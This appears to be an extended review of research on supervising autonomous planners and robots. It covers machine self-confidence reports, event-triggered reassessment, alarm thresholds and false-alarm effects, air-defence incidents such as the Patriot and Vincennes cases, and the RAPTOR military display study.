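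Before some of the tasks, participants saw a one-sentence report that the robot had "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence of reaching the goal. Some participants got informed reports, which the software calculated from 100 simulations. Others got reports that the software picked at random. Everyone also did tasks with no report. The researchers also varied the robot's driving, giving some participants a robot that made about half its moves at random.

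Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls this effect moderate, but its chi-squared figure implies a fairly small one. Teams also aborted more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions. Aborting could be the right decision, since it carried a smaller penalty than failing. The comparison left out random reports, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reports being accurate.

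Self-reported trust rose slightly with informed reports, but the increase was not statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a large effect on trust.

The clearest effect was that participants drove more themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after better ones. Conlon and colleagues measured the split in driving by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 30 robot moves and 10 human moves would give 0.5. Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A badly calibrated planner could therefore lead them to accept a poor plan by reporting "very good", or reject a sound one by reporting "bad".

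Even an accurate label can hide a serious risk. On the study's scale, the convoy's score of 0.33 counts as "good" confidence, although the convoy is stranded in one run out of five.

### Noticing that the estimate has gone stale

An assessment made before the mission depends on conditions staying as the planner modelled them. If rain turns the road to mud at minute 10, the convoy's score of 0.33 is out of date, but a supervisor who saw it at the briefing may still be relying on it. Repeating all the simulations every few seconds would keep the score current, but this can take too long or need too much computing power.

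Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed repeating them only when events look unlikely under the planner's own model. They call the method event-triggered outcome assessment, and it works as follows:

1. Before the mission, the software simulates the plan many times and reports a first outcome assessment.
2. It stores the states that the simulations predict for each moment, such as the range of positions the convoy might be in at minute 20.
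3. During the mission, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment and calculates how surprising the observation is.
4. If the surprise passes a threshold, it simulates the rest of the mission from the current state, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new assessment. Otherwise the old assessment stands.

Step 3 uses the surprise index, which is the model's total probability for all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It ranges from 1 for an ordinary observation to 0 for an extremely surprising one.

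Suppose that at minute 20 the convoy's average position in the simulations is 10 kilometres along the road, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of half a kilometre. If the convoy is actually at 9.5 kilometres, the index is about 0.32 and the software does not run a new assessment. If it is at 9 kilometres, the index is about 0.046, which is below the 2023 paper's threshold of 0.05, so the software runs a new assessment.

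A convoy at 11 kilometres would also score 0.046. The index shows only that the model's predictions were off, so operators need the new simulations to tell whether the difference helps or harms the mission.

The software usually monitors several quantities and uses the lowest index among them, which makes chance triggers more common. Even with a perfect model, one observation in 20 has an index below 0.05. With three unrelated quantities, about one check in seven would have at least one index that low. A chance trigger uses computing time, but it need not interrupt the supervisor if the new assessment matches the old one.

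### How well the trigger works

Conlon and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation without people. A vehicle had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid with craters and dust. It chose the destination with the highest assessed confidence. When the map stayed accurate, the event-triggered version did no better than a single assessment at the start, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved at step 10 and the vehicle was not informed, the event-triggered version made significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In a second test, confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

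In a follow-up study, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir sent a wheeled robot along a fixed route in simulation and in a laboratory, with 20 runs for each condition. In the laboratory, sandbags served as the rough ground and a large cardboard box blocked the path. The table gives the average surprise index.

| Condition | Simulation | Live robot |
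|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The model omits the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An unexpected obstacle blocks the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index separated the conditions in both settings, but less sharply on the live robot.

The researchers also tried seven trigger thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more assessments, which kept the reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time. Checking the surprise index took 0.003 seconds, but a new outcome assessment took 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. The robot was supposed to finish its drive within 60 seconds, but the researchers stopped that clock during assessments. A 46-second wait would hardly matter to a convoy, but an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would travel more than 11 kilometres in that time.

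Conlon and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the triggered assessments with the ones the same software would have produced by reassessing at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the trigger can save computing time while keeping the estimate fairly up to date, but not that missions with a score of 0.8 succeed more often than missions with a score of 0.6.

There is little evidence yet on whether event-triggered reports help supervisors. The 2024 paper includes ten demonstration runs in which a box blocked the robot and the software reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box and handed control back. The software then reassessed and reported "very good confidence", and the supervisor let the robot finish the drive by itself. But the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked. A page on Conlon's website, *Evaluating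 a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a live robot that updated its assessment while they also did other tasks. This setup is much closer to a supervisor's job, but the page gives no results.

### Confident and wrong

The main weakness of machine self-confidence is that the planner calculates it from its own model of the world. If the model is wrong, the confidence can be wrong in the same way.

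The Air Force tool proposed an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. If a planner's model left out cloud, the weapon could hit its target in every simulated run, and the plan would score 1. The surprise index would not help either if it tracked only aircraft positions and times, because the aircraft would be exactly where the model predicted and the first surprising observation would be the weapon missing its target.

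Even when the index registers a problem, the new assessment may not take it into account. In one of the robot simulations, the robot could not sense the rough ground that was slowing it down. A new set of simulations would have started from the robot's actual position, and so included the time already lost, but it would still have assumed smooth ground ahead. In the live tests, the robot identified obstacles from printed tags, which an enemy won't provide. A supervisor should therefore be able to see both the surprise index and the confidence score, as on the demonstration screen. High confidence together with repeated surprises suggests that the model is missing something.

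A confident error by an automated system can be deadly. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. Patriot classifies and engages targets rather than planning missions, but its crews, like the operators of an AI planner, had to decide whether to accept the system's output. According to the board of inquiry summary that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were meant to cover such missiles worldwide, and they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft had also failed to respond to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault on board.

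The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The symbol did not show how loose the classification criteria were. The crew also had a limited picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. Their training had taught them to trust the system and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

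On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. A confidence score based on the same broad criteria would probably have reassured the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the aircraft met those criteria.

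### Checks from outside the model

One remedy is to check the assumptions behind the planner. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) describes small programs called assumption checkers, which track whether the designers' assumptions about the environment, hardware and task still hold. For the infrared weapon, a checker could compare the forecast with the assumption of clear sky. Unlike the plan entries in the previous section, these assumptions apply to every plan the planner writes.

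Israelsen and colleagues point out the limits of this approach. A sophisticated planner relies on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter, and a checker may report a broken assumption that makes no difference to the mission's result.

Software can also test whether conditions are unfamiliar without knowing which assumption has failed. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) did this in *Robotic self-assessment of competence* for a robot looking for people in an office building. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far that list is from the one for the most similar place it has already seen. It converts this distance into a probability that the place is known. The researchers set the scale so that a typical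 pair of similar places, such as a park and a forest, scores 0.5. At twice that distance, the probability drops to about 0.06.

If the probability is too low, the robot asks a human whether it is doing its job well there and remembers the answer. In a demonstration on recorded images, the human confirmed that the robot could find people in corridors, but said that it could not in a laboratory room, where furniture hid them. On a second trip, the software recognised both places and no longer needed to ask.

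The study tested one robot in one building and did not include a user study. Applying the idea to battle plans raises two difficulties. An enemy may use familiar forces in an unfamiliar way, so the situation looks known when it isn't. The method also relies on a human who can judge the machine's work. A person could easily judge whether the robot had spotted the people in a room, but an air battle manager would find it harder to judge a plan built around another service's missiles.

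The remaining option is a separate monitor that predicts when the planner will be wrong. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Cognitive Shadow, a tool that learns to copy experts' decisions. A second model learns from the first one's past errors to estimate how reliable the first is in each kind of situation. It may therefore have little basis for an estimate in situations that are new to both models. The published experiment doesn't test the monitor. In it, 35 people, mostly students, classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect without AI help and were right about 81% of the time. Later phases will add the tool.

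A staff can build a simpler monitor by counting invalid plans. Suppose a planner normally produces valid plans 97% of the time, the best score in DASH-3, and three of its next 20 plans are invalid. If the planner were still performing normally and the errors were unrelated, three or more failures in 20 would happen only about 2% of the time, so the staff would have good reason to stop and find out what has changed. But someone has to check all 20 plans using information the planner doesn't have. A reviewer working from the same data, which omits the weather, will also approve the infrared plan.

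## Deciding when to alert the supervisor

Monitoring software needs a threshold for how much evidence of a departure from the plan should trigger an alert to the supervisor. Lowering the threshold catches more departures but causes more false alarms. Waiting for more reports can reduce both missed departures and false alarms, but it uses up time the supervisor may need to act.

### Why most alerts can be false

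Engineers and psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse when to alert the supervisor. The hit rate is the share of real departures from the plan that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger one. The base rate is how common real departures are.

Suppose software makes 1,000 checks during a mission and 20 of them occur during a real departure from the plan, a base rate of 2%. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the software gives 20 × 0.9 = 18 true alerts and 980 × 0.05 = 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are real. The table compares these results with those for a stricter threshold.

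| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | 18 | 15 |
| False alarms | 49 | About 10 |
| Missed departures | 2 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 27% | About 60% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% produces many false alarms because it applies to 980 harmless checks, while the hit rate applies to only 20 departures. If there were two real departures instead of 20, the lower threshold would give about two true alerts and 50 false alarms. Alerts about the AI planner have the same problem. If 3% of its plans are invalid, only about 36% of the alerts from a checking program with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be correct.

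Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can learn from experience what share of alerts is real, but not the underlying hit and false-alarm rates. Operators can also learn how often the absence of an alert means that nothing is wrong. In the invented case, when there is no alert, the mission is on plan 99.8% of the time with the lower threshold and 99.5% with the stricter one. A supervisor would hardly notice that difference, even though missed departures rise from two to five.

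Changing the threshold doesn't make the software any better at telling departures from harmless events. The usual measure of that ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The lower threshold gives 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.9 and the stricter one gives 0.67 − (−2.33) = 3.0, so the two columns could easily describe the same software. Reducing both errors at once requires better data, a better method or more time.

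Designers can also set a limit on false alarms and then catch as many real events as that limit allows. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that listens for road hazards hidden from view. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% of the time windows checked produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. These rates are rough, because they come from about six minutes of hazard-free recording. The limit should be set in alerts per hour, because a percentage alone doesn't show how often people will be interrupted. Here, the 1% limit produced about one false alarm a minute, which few people would tolerate.

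### What a miss and an interruption cost

Compared with the stricter threshold, the lower one prevents three misses and adds about 39 false alarms. If M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm, the lower threshold is better when:

3M > 39F, or M > 13F

If each false alarm takes a minute of the supervisor's attention, the lower threshold is worthwhile when preventing a miss is worth more than 13 minutes of attention. It clearly is when a miss could lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew, but this is much less obvious for a late supply truck. Different types of departure from the plan therefore need different thresholds.

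*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to avoid misses. This makes sense if people respond to every alert. But suppose the supervisor acts on 60% of alerts when most are false and on 95% when most are real. The supervisor would deal with about 11 of the 18 departures the lower threshold catches and about 14 of the 15 the stricter one catches, so the stricter threshold would prevent more harm despite its lower hit rate.

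### Waiting for better evidence

US air traffic controllers have tools that make different trade-offs between warning time and accuracy. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes two of them. Conflict Alert uses the current speed and heading of aircraft to predict whether two will come too close within the next two or three minutes. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. This gives controllers much more time to reroute an aircraft, but they generally believed that Conflict Probe gave too many false or unhelpful alerts.

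A longer forecast leaves more time for something to change. For example, one of the aircraft may turn, and the predicted conflict never happens. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes the same point about warning drivers of an approaching ambulance.

How long the software can wait before alerting the supervisor depends on when an alert would come too late to be useful. Suppose that fog may close a helicopter's landing zone. The pilot would have to divert by minute 40, and the supervisor needs eight minutes to notice the alert, check the weather and give the order, so the software has to decide by minute 32 whether to send the alert. Waiting for a new forecast due at minute 30 may prevent a false alarm, but if the forecast isn't due until minute 35, the software has to decide using the old one.

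*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many alerts were very brief. Software could remove some of the brief alerts by waiting until a problem has lasted several seconds. That delay would make little difference with a 20-minute warning but could matter with a two-minute one.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

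Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action and feeling free to do other work while the alert system is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007). Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Each person did 80 trials, half of which contained a failure.

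One group had no aid and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which type of error to expect.

The false alarms hurt performance more than the misses did. Participants whose aid was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose aid was prone to misses and 0.82 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than people with no aid at telling failures from normal readings. They appeared to be checking the gauge after each alert, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

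Their joystick control also suffered while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. False alarms seem to have reduced their reliance as well as their compliance, possibly because false alarms are very noticeable and people who notice many errors may stop trusting the aid altogether. Manzey and colleagues list a later experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler among those that also found false alarms affecting both reliance and compliance.

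Another experiment supported a lower alert threshold. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots did a joystick task while watching for aircraft that would pass too close. Twelve pilots used an alert system with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and another 12 used one with 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with more false alarms were much better at identifying conflicts (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and slightly better at controlling the joystick.

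The difference may come from how often the alerts were correct. About 70% were correct in the pilot experiment, even at the lower threshold, compared with 56% for the aid prone to false alarms in the student experiment. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy, and they warned against applying the result to systems in which most alerts are false. Both experiments had far more real events than a normal mission would.

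Manzey and colleagues varied the share of real alerts directly, in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers changed only how often faults occurred, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were real. Participants could not check whether an alarm was right.

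By the second half of one experiment, participants responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were real. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, though ignoring the alarms was often sensible because a wrong response lost as many points as a right one earned. On a real mission, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm.

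In the second experiment, participants could check alarms against other data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. This benefit remained when the checks took more effort, though a heavier workload from other tasks affected it. An alert about a late tanker should therefore include the tanker's last reported position and the time of that report. If the supervisor has to search three screens for this information, being able to check the alert may help little during a busy hour.

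### Evidence from working controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for a cry-wolf effect in real operations. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to see which alerts were false, whether an aircraft changed course, and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and these facilities did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

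Controllers were already watching the aircraft and had often acted before the alert, so it served as a backup for their own judgement. This fits the finding that people cope better with false alarms when they can check them. The supervisor of an AI planner did not help write the plan, and so may be less able to check an alert. The study compared only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways, such as traffic and experience.

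The share of unhelpful alerts can be much higher than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in US facilities handling aircraft between airports. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so the estimates may include some real warnings that controllers ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false over 11 months in West African airspace. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47% is weak evidence that none would occur when nearly all alerts are false.

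Computer security has a similar problem. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the security vendor Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said that 83% were false. It also cites research showing that analysts learn to ignore classes of alert that normal local activity can explain. An attacker could exploit this by triggering harmless alerts of one type before a real attack.

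### How accurate an alert system needs to be

Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies to estimate how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They put the threshold at about 65% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were real. A designer therefore can't use these studies to decide whether it is good enough for 27% or 60% of alerts to be real.

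Percentage correct is also a poor target when departures are rare. In the invented case, software that never gave an alert would be right in 98% of checks, because 980 of the 1,000 are harmless. The lower threshold would be right in only 95%, even though it catches 18 of the 20 departures. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe. It passed their 65% mark when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft that correctly triggered no alert, and failed when they left those pairs out.

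More recent work casts doubt on any general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of the experiments behind that rule used difficult detection tasks. An earlier study found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when the errors were easy to see. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI tool missed a fault and highlighted a healthy area at the same time, which did more harm than the two errors did separately. A mission alert that flags the wrong vehicle could have the same effect, because the supervisor would be looking in the wrong place.

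People also do not always adjust to an alert system's accuracy. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants in an experiment with false alarms ignored warning sounds in both the more reliable and the less reliable conditions. Designers should measure how supervisors respond to a new alert system, because error rates alone may not predict their responses.

### Alerts that show likelihood

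A graded alert shows the supervisor how likely a problem is, for example with amber for "possible" and red for "probable". This could keep the early warnings that a low threshold provides without making every alert look equally urgent.

In the invented case, red could mark events that pass the stricter threshold and amber those that pass only the lower one. About 60% of red alerts would be real (15 true and about 10 false), but only 7% of amber alerts would be (three true and about 39 false). A supervisor who ignores amber would again miss five departures. The amber level is useful only if the supervisor can check those alerts quickly, perhaps during a quiet minute.

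Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while also judging whether a set of four numbers came from a signal or from noise, with help from a simulated monitor. The researchers concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alerts did not change tracking performance, but they improved performance on the monitoring task when tracking was difficult.

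Wickens and Colcombe tested whether pilots did better when a conflict alert had an extra "maybe" level for near misses and narrow conflicts. Compared with a simple alert, the extra level did not improve overall accuracy in either of their two experiments, and in the first it made joystick control slightly worse. Only about half of the "maybe" alerts were real, so they were not very informative.

The results were better in Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Participants trusted graded alarms more than simple ones, followed them more often, and did better on both the alarm task and their other work. Being able to check alarms improved performance on the alarm task with both types, but checking harmed the other work only with simple alarms. The best results came from combining graded alarms with a way to check them.

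These were laboratory tasks with clear right answers, so it is uncertain how well the benefits would carry over to a headquarters. Security analysts face a problem more like that of a headquarters, because missing an attack usually does much more harm than investigating a harmless event. But *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how different confidence displays affect analysts' decisions when one error is so much worse than the other.

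### Grouping, ranking and silencing

A good threshold can still produce too many alerts at once. If a sandstorm delays six vehicles, the supervisor needs one alert about the storm, with the affected vehicles listed underneath. Software should group alerts when it has evidence of a shared cause, because alerts that merely arrive together may be unrelated. But a group can hide a separate problem. If one of the six vehicles has also lost its radio, the supervisor may assume that the storm explains its silence. A new type of problem should therefore trigger its own alert, even if the vehicle is already in a group.

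The software should rank alerts by the harm a departure from the plan could cause and the time left to prevent it. This extends the alert values discussed earlier. A list in order of arrival can hide an urgent alert, and *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites an argument that serial alarm lists mask alarms in this way. But a ranked list can also leave an alert at the bottom after it has become urgent. A truck that is slightly late may be unimportant at noon and urgent at one o'clock, so the software needs to recalculate the order as time runs out.

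Sound is best kept for the highest-ranked alerts. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots identified conflicts more accurately with spoken alerts than with coloured ones, but when there were more false alarms, the spoken alerts seemed to disrupt the pilots' joystick control slightly. If lower-ranked alerts are silent, however, a supervisor who is looking at another screen won't know about them.

Supervisors also need a way to silence an alert they have dealt with. Otherwise, a unit that hovers around a threshold can set off the same alert repeatedly. Stanton et al. describe how dangerous conditions can develop in industrial plants when alarms keep switching on and off, because operators tend to acknowledge the alarms before locating them. Separate limits for starting and clearing an alert would help. For example, an alert could start when a vehicle is ten minutes late and clear only when the delay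 falls below seven. The alert would then sometimes stay on after the problem had become harmless.

Silencing an alert needs limits like those SRI's assistant put on repeated alerts, and should end early if the problem gets worse. The supervisor may treat the quiet as evidence that the problem is over. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists a similar hazard for software that checks whether aircraft are following their clearances: a controller who relies on the alerts may miss a deviation that doesn't trigger one. A silenced alert should therefore stay on the screen, with the time it will sound again.

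## Showing departures on the display

Once an alert gets the supervisor to look at the screen, the display has to show how large the departure is, which direction it goes in (early or late, left or right of the route), and how it will affect the mission. When the ammunition convoy reaches checkpoint A eight minutes late, a display that shows only "A: minute 38" leaves the supervisor to work out what that means for the bridge.

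### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian fighter. In the last minutes before the ship fired, people in its combat information centre reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation found from the ship's recordings that the aircraft had been climbing since take-off.

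The ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers were watching did not show it. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller readout, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigation concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress may have led people to distort what they read. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nonetheless recommended more work on how the displays presented vital information.

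The Navy responded with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced officers made similar mistakes in simulations with the existing equipment. They remembered ascending aircraft as descending, confused track 7003 with track 7033, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some also kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later.

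The researchers' prototype put an arrow beside each aircraft's altitude to show whether it was climbing, level or descending. A panel called the track profile plotted the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and replayed its past path whenever an officer selected the aircraft. The plot also showed the range of the aircraft's and the ship's weapons, so an officer could see at a glance whether either could hit the other.

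Another panel, the response manager, compared the crew's actions with a plan. It showed on a time chart the actions that the ship's orders called for, with the best period for each, and marked the ones the crew had taken. An officer could see when a radio warning was due but nobody had sent it.

Eight expert teams tested an early version, in a study that focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous aircraft, two with only the usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the prototype 66% of the time.

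These are good results from suitable participants, but the main findings do not cover the error that started the programme, firing at a harmless aircraft. A display that helps crews defend themselves more quickly could also make them quicker to make that mistake. The experiment also tested all the panels together, so it can't show how much the altitude arrow or the response manager contributed.

One panel used coloured squares to show how well an aircraft's behaviour matched the template for a known threat. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. Morrison and colleagues do not give the officers' reasons, but a coloured square shows only that something doesn't fit, and the officer still has to find out by how much and in which direction.

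*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes plans for a larger experiment. Eight six-person teams would get both the prototype display and special training, and another eight would get neither. This could show whether the combination worked, but not how much each part contributed. Five other teams had used the display without the training, mainly so that the researchers could refine the procedure.

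### Ecological interface design

The track profile lets an officer see a relationship, such as whether an aircraft is within range, that they would otherwise have to calculate from several numbers. Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex systems such as power plants, is a general method for designing displays that do this. Designers first study the goals of the work, the physical limits on what people can do, and how the two are related. They then draw those relationships on the screen.

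For the convoy, the analysis would start with the purpose, which is to let the battalion hold its position overnight. Below that are the time and fuel available, then the activities of driving and crossing the bridge, then the speed of the trucks and the strength of the bridge, and finally where everything is. A problem at a lower level can affect the levels above it. If mud slows the trucks, the convoy uses up its slack, the bridge closes before it arrives, and the battalion has no ammunition. If a display shows only positions, the supervisor has to work out these consequences.

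The method also lets people move between an overview and the details. In *Raptor*, Hall (2009) compares this to a warning light in a car. The driver sees the light, checks the gauges, learns from the temperature gauge that the engine is too hot, and then has to inspect only the cooling system.

Some evidence for the method comes from outside the military. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe a 2007 study by Jamieson in which petrochemical operators performed better and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with their existing one.

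### What RAPTOR shows

RAPTOR (Representation Aiding Portrayal of Tactical Operations Resources) is a prototype display for US Army battalion commanders, based on designs by Kevin Bennett of Wright State University and his colleagues. Daniel Hall, an Army major, described and tested it in his master's thesis.

The spatial synchronisation display is a map showing the terrain, friendly and enemy units, and the points where units have to coordinate. The temporal synchronisation display is a timetable with a row for each unit and time running from left to right. The cells describe each unit's tasks, a thin blue line marks the present, and thick grey lines mark the times when units have to coordinate. If one company had to open a lane through a minefield before another drove through, the handover would appear as a point on the map and a grey line on the timetable.

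The friendly resource display has separate bars for ammunition, fuel, personnel, tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. Each bar shrinks as the unit uses or loses that resource, and a number shows the exact amount left. A bar is green at 85% or above, amber from 70% to 84%, red from 50% to 69%, and black below 50%. The unit takes the colour of the resource with the lowest percentage, both here and on the map. A battalion with all its vehicles and people, 84% of its ammunition and 69% of its fuel is therefore red. The commander can move down from the battalion to a company, a platoon or a single vehicle to find the cause.

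These colours compare what is left with a full load, not with the plan. Hall says a change of colour can mean either that something has gone wrong or that the unit has used what the plan expected. If the plan expected 60% of the fuel to remain by now, a unit with 65% has more than planned, but its bar is red. If the plan expected 84% and the unit has 71%, it has used far too much, but the bar is amber at both levels.

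The enemy resource display counts the vehicles that the battalion has found, suspects are there, or has disabled. The force-ratio display compares the two sides' strength. One bar shows the friendly total and another the enemy total, and a line between their ends leads into a graph of how the ratio has changed. The line is blue when the friendly side is stronger and red when the enemy is. Darker shading shows the actual ratio and lighter shading the planned one. The planned ratio is essential because, under Army doctrine, an attack on a defended position needs a ratio of at least three to one. The line would presumably still be blue at two to one, even though the attacking force would be below that minimum.

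The plan review mode compares the plan with events most directly. It adds a second set of unit icons to the map, each marked with a black X, to show where the units should have been. It also marks the planned colour beside each resource bar. A slider lets the commander go back through the battle to see when a unit fell behind.

If the convoy travelled at 30 kilometres an hour, its X would be four kilometres past checkpoint A at minute 38, while its real icon would be at A. The commander would immediately see the size and direction of the departure, but the consequence would be harder to see. Moving the slider past the present shows the original plan without recalculating it from where the units are now, so the display would still show the convoy reaching the bridge at minute 70.

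### How well RAPTOR worked

Hall tested RAPTOR with 16 male US Army officers (14 majors and two lieutenant colonels). All but one had combat experience in Iraq or Afghanistan. Eight used RAPTOR and eight used a comparison interface modelled on the Army's existing system, FBCB2. Each officer played a battalion commander in two 25-minute simulations, one of an attack on a defended position in the desert and one of a raid on insurgents in a town. Before starting, each officer trained for about an hour and had to score 100% on a test of how their interface worked.

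The comparison interface had a similar map, but its unit icons did not change colour, and most other information came in written reports. To find out how much fuel the battalion had, an officer had to open a report for each company and work out the total. The timetable and the sketches of alternative courses of action were in a paper copy of the operation order.

The table gives the averages for both simulations together.

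| Measure | RAPTOR | Comparison interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a situation report | 198 seconds | 363 seconds |
| Correct items in the report, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to report critical information once it was available | 38 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Correct reports of critical information, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to choose a course of action once its conditions were met | 81 seconds | 94 seconds |
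| Self-rated workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times the officer looked at the paper order | 0.4 | 6.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in time to choose a course of action. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (Hall, Shattuck and Bennett, 2012), the published version of the study, calls RAPTOR dramatically more effective than the existing interface.

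The differences are large, even though familiarity probably put RAPTOR at a disadvantage: all eight officers in the comparison group had used FBCB2 before, and none of the 16 had used RAPTOR. But the way some of the measures were set up favoured RAPTOR. Officers with the comparison interface had to consult the paper order because only it had the timetable. An officer who did not rate their workload within 30 seconds automatically got a 7, on the assumption that they were too busy to answer.

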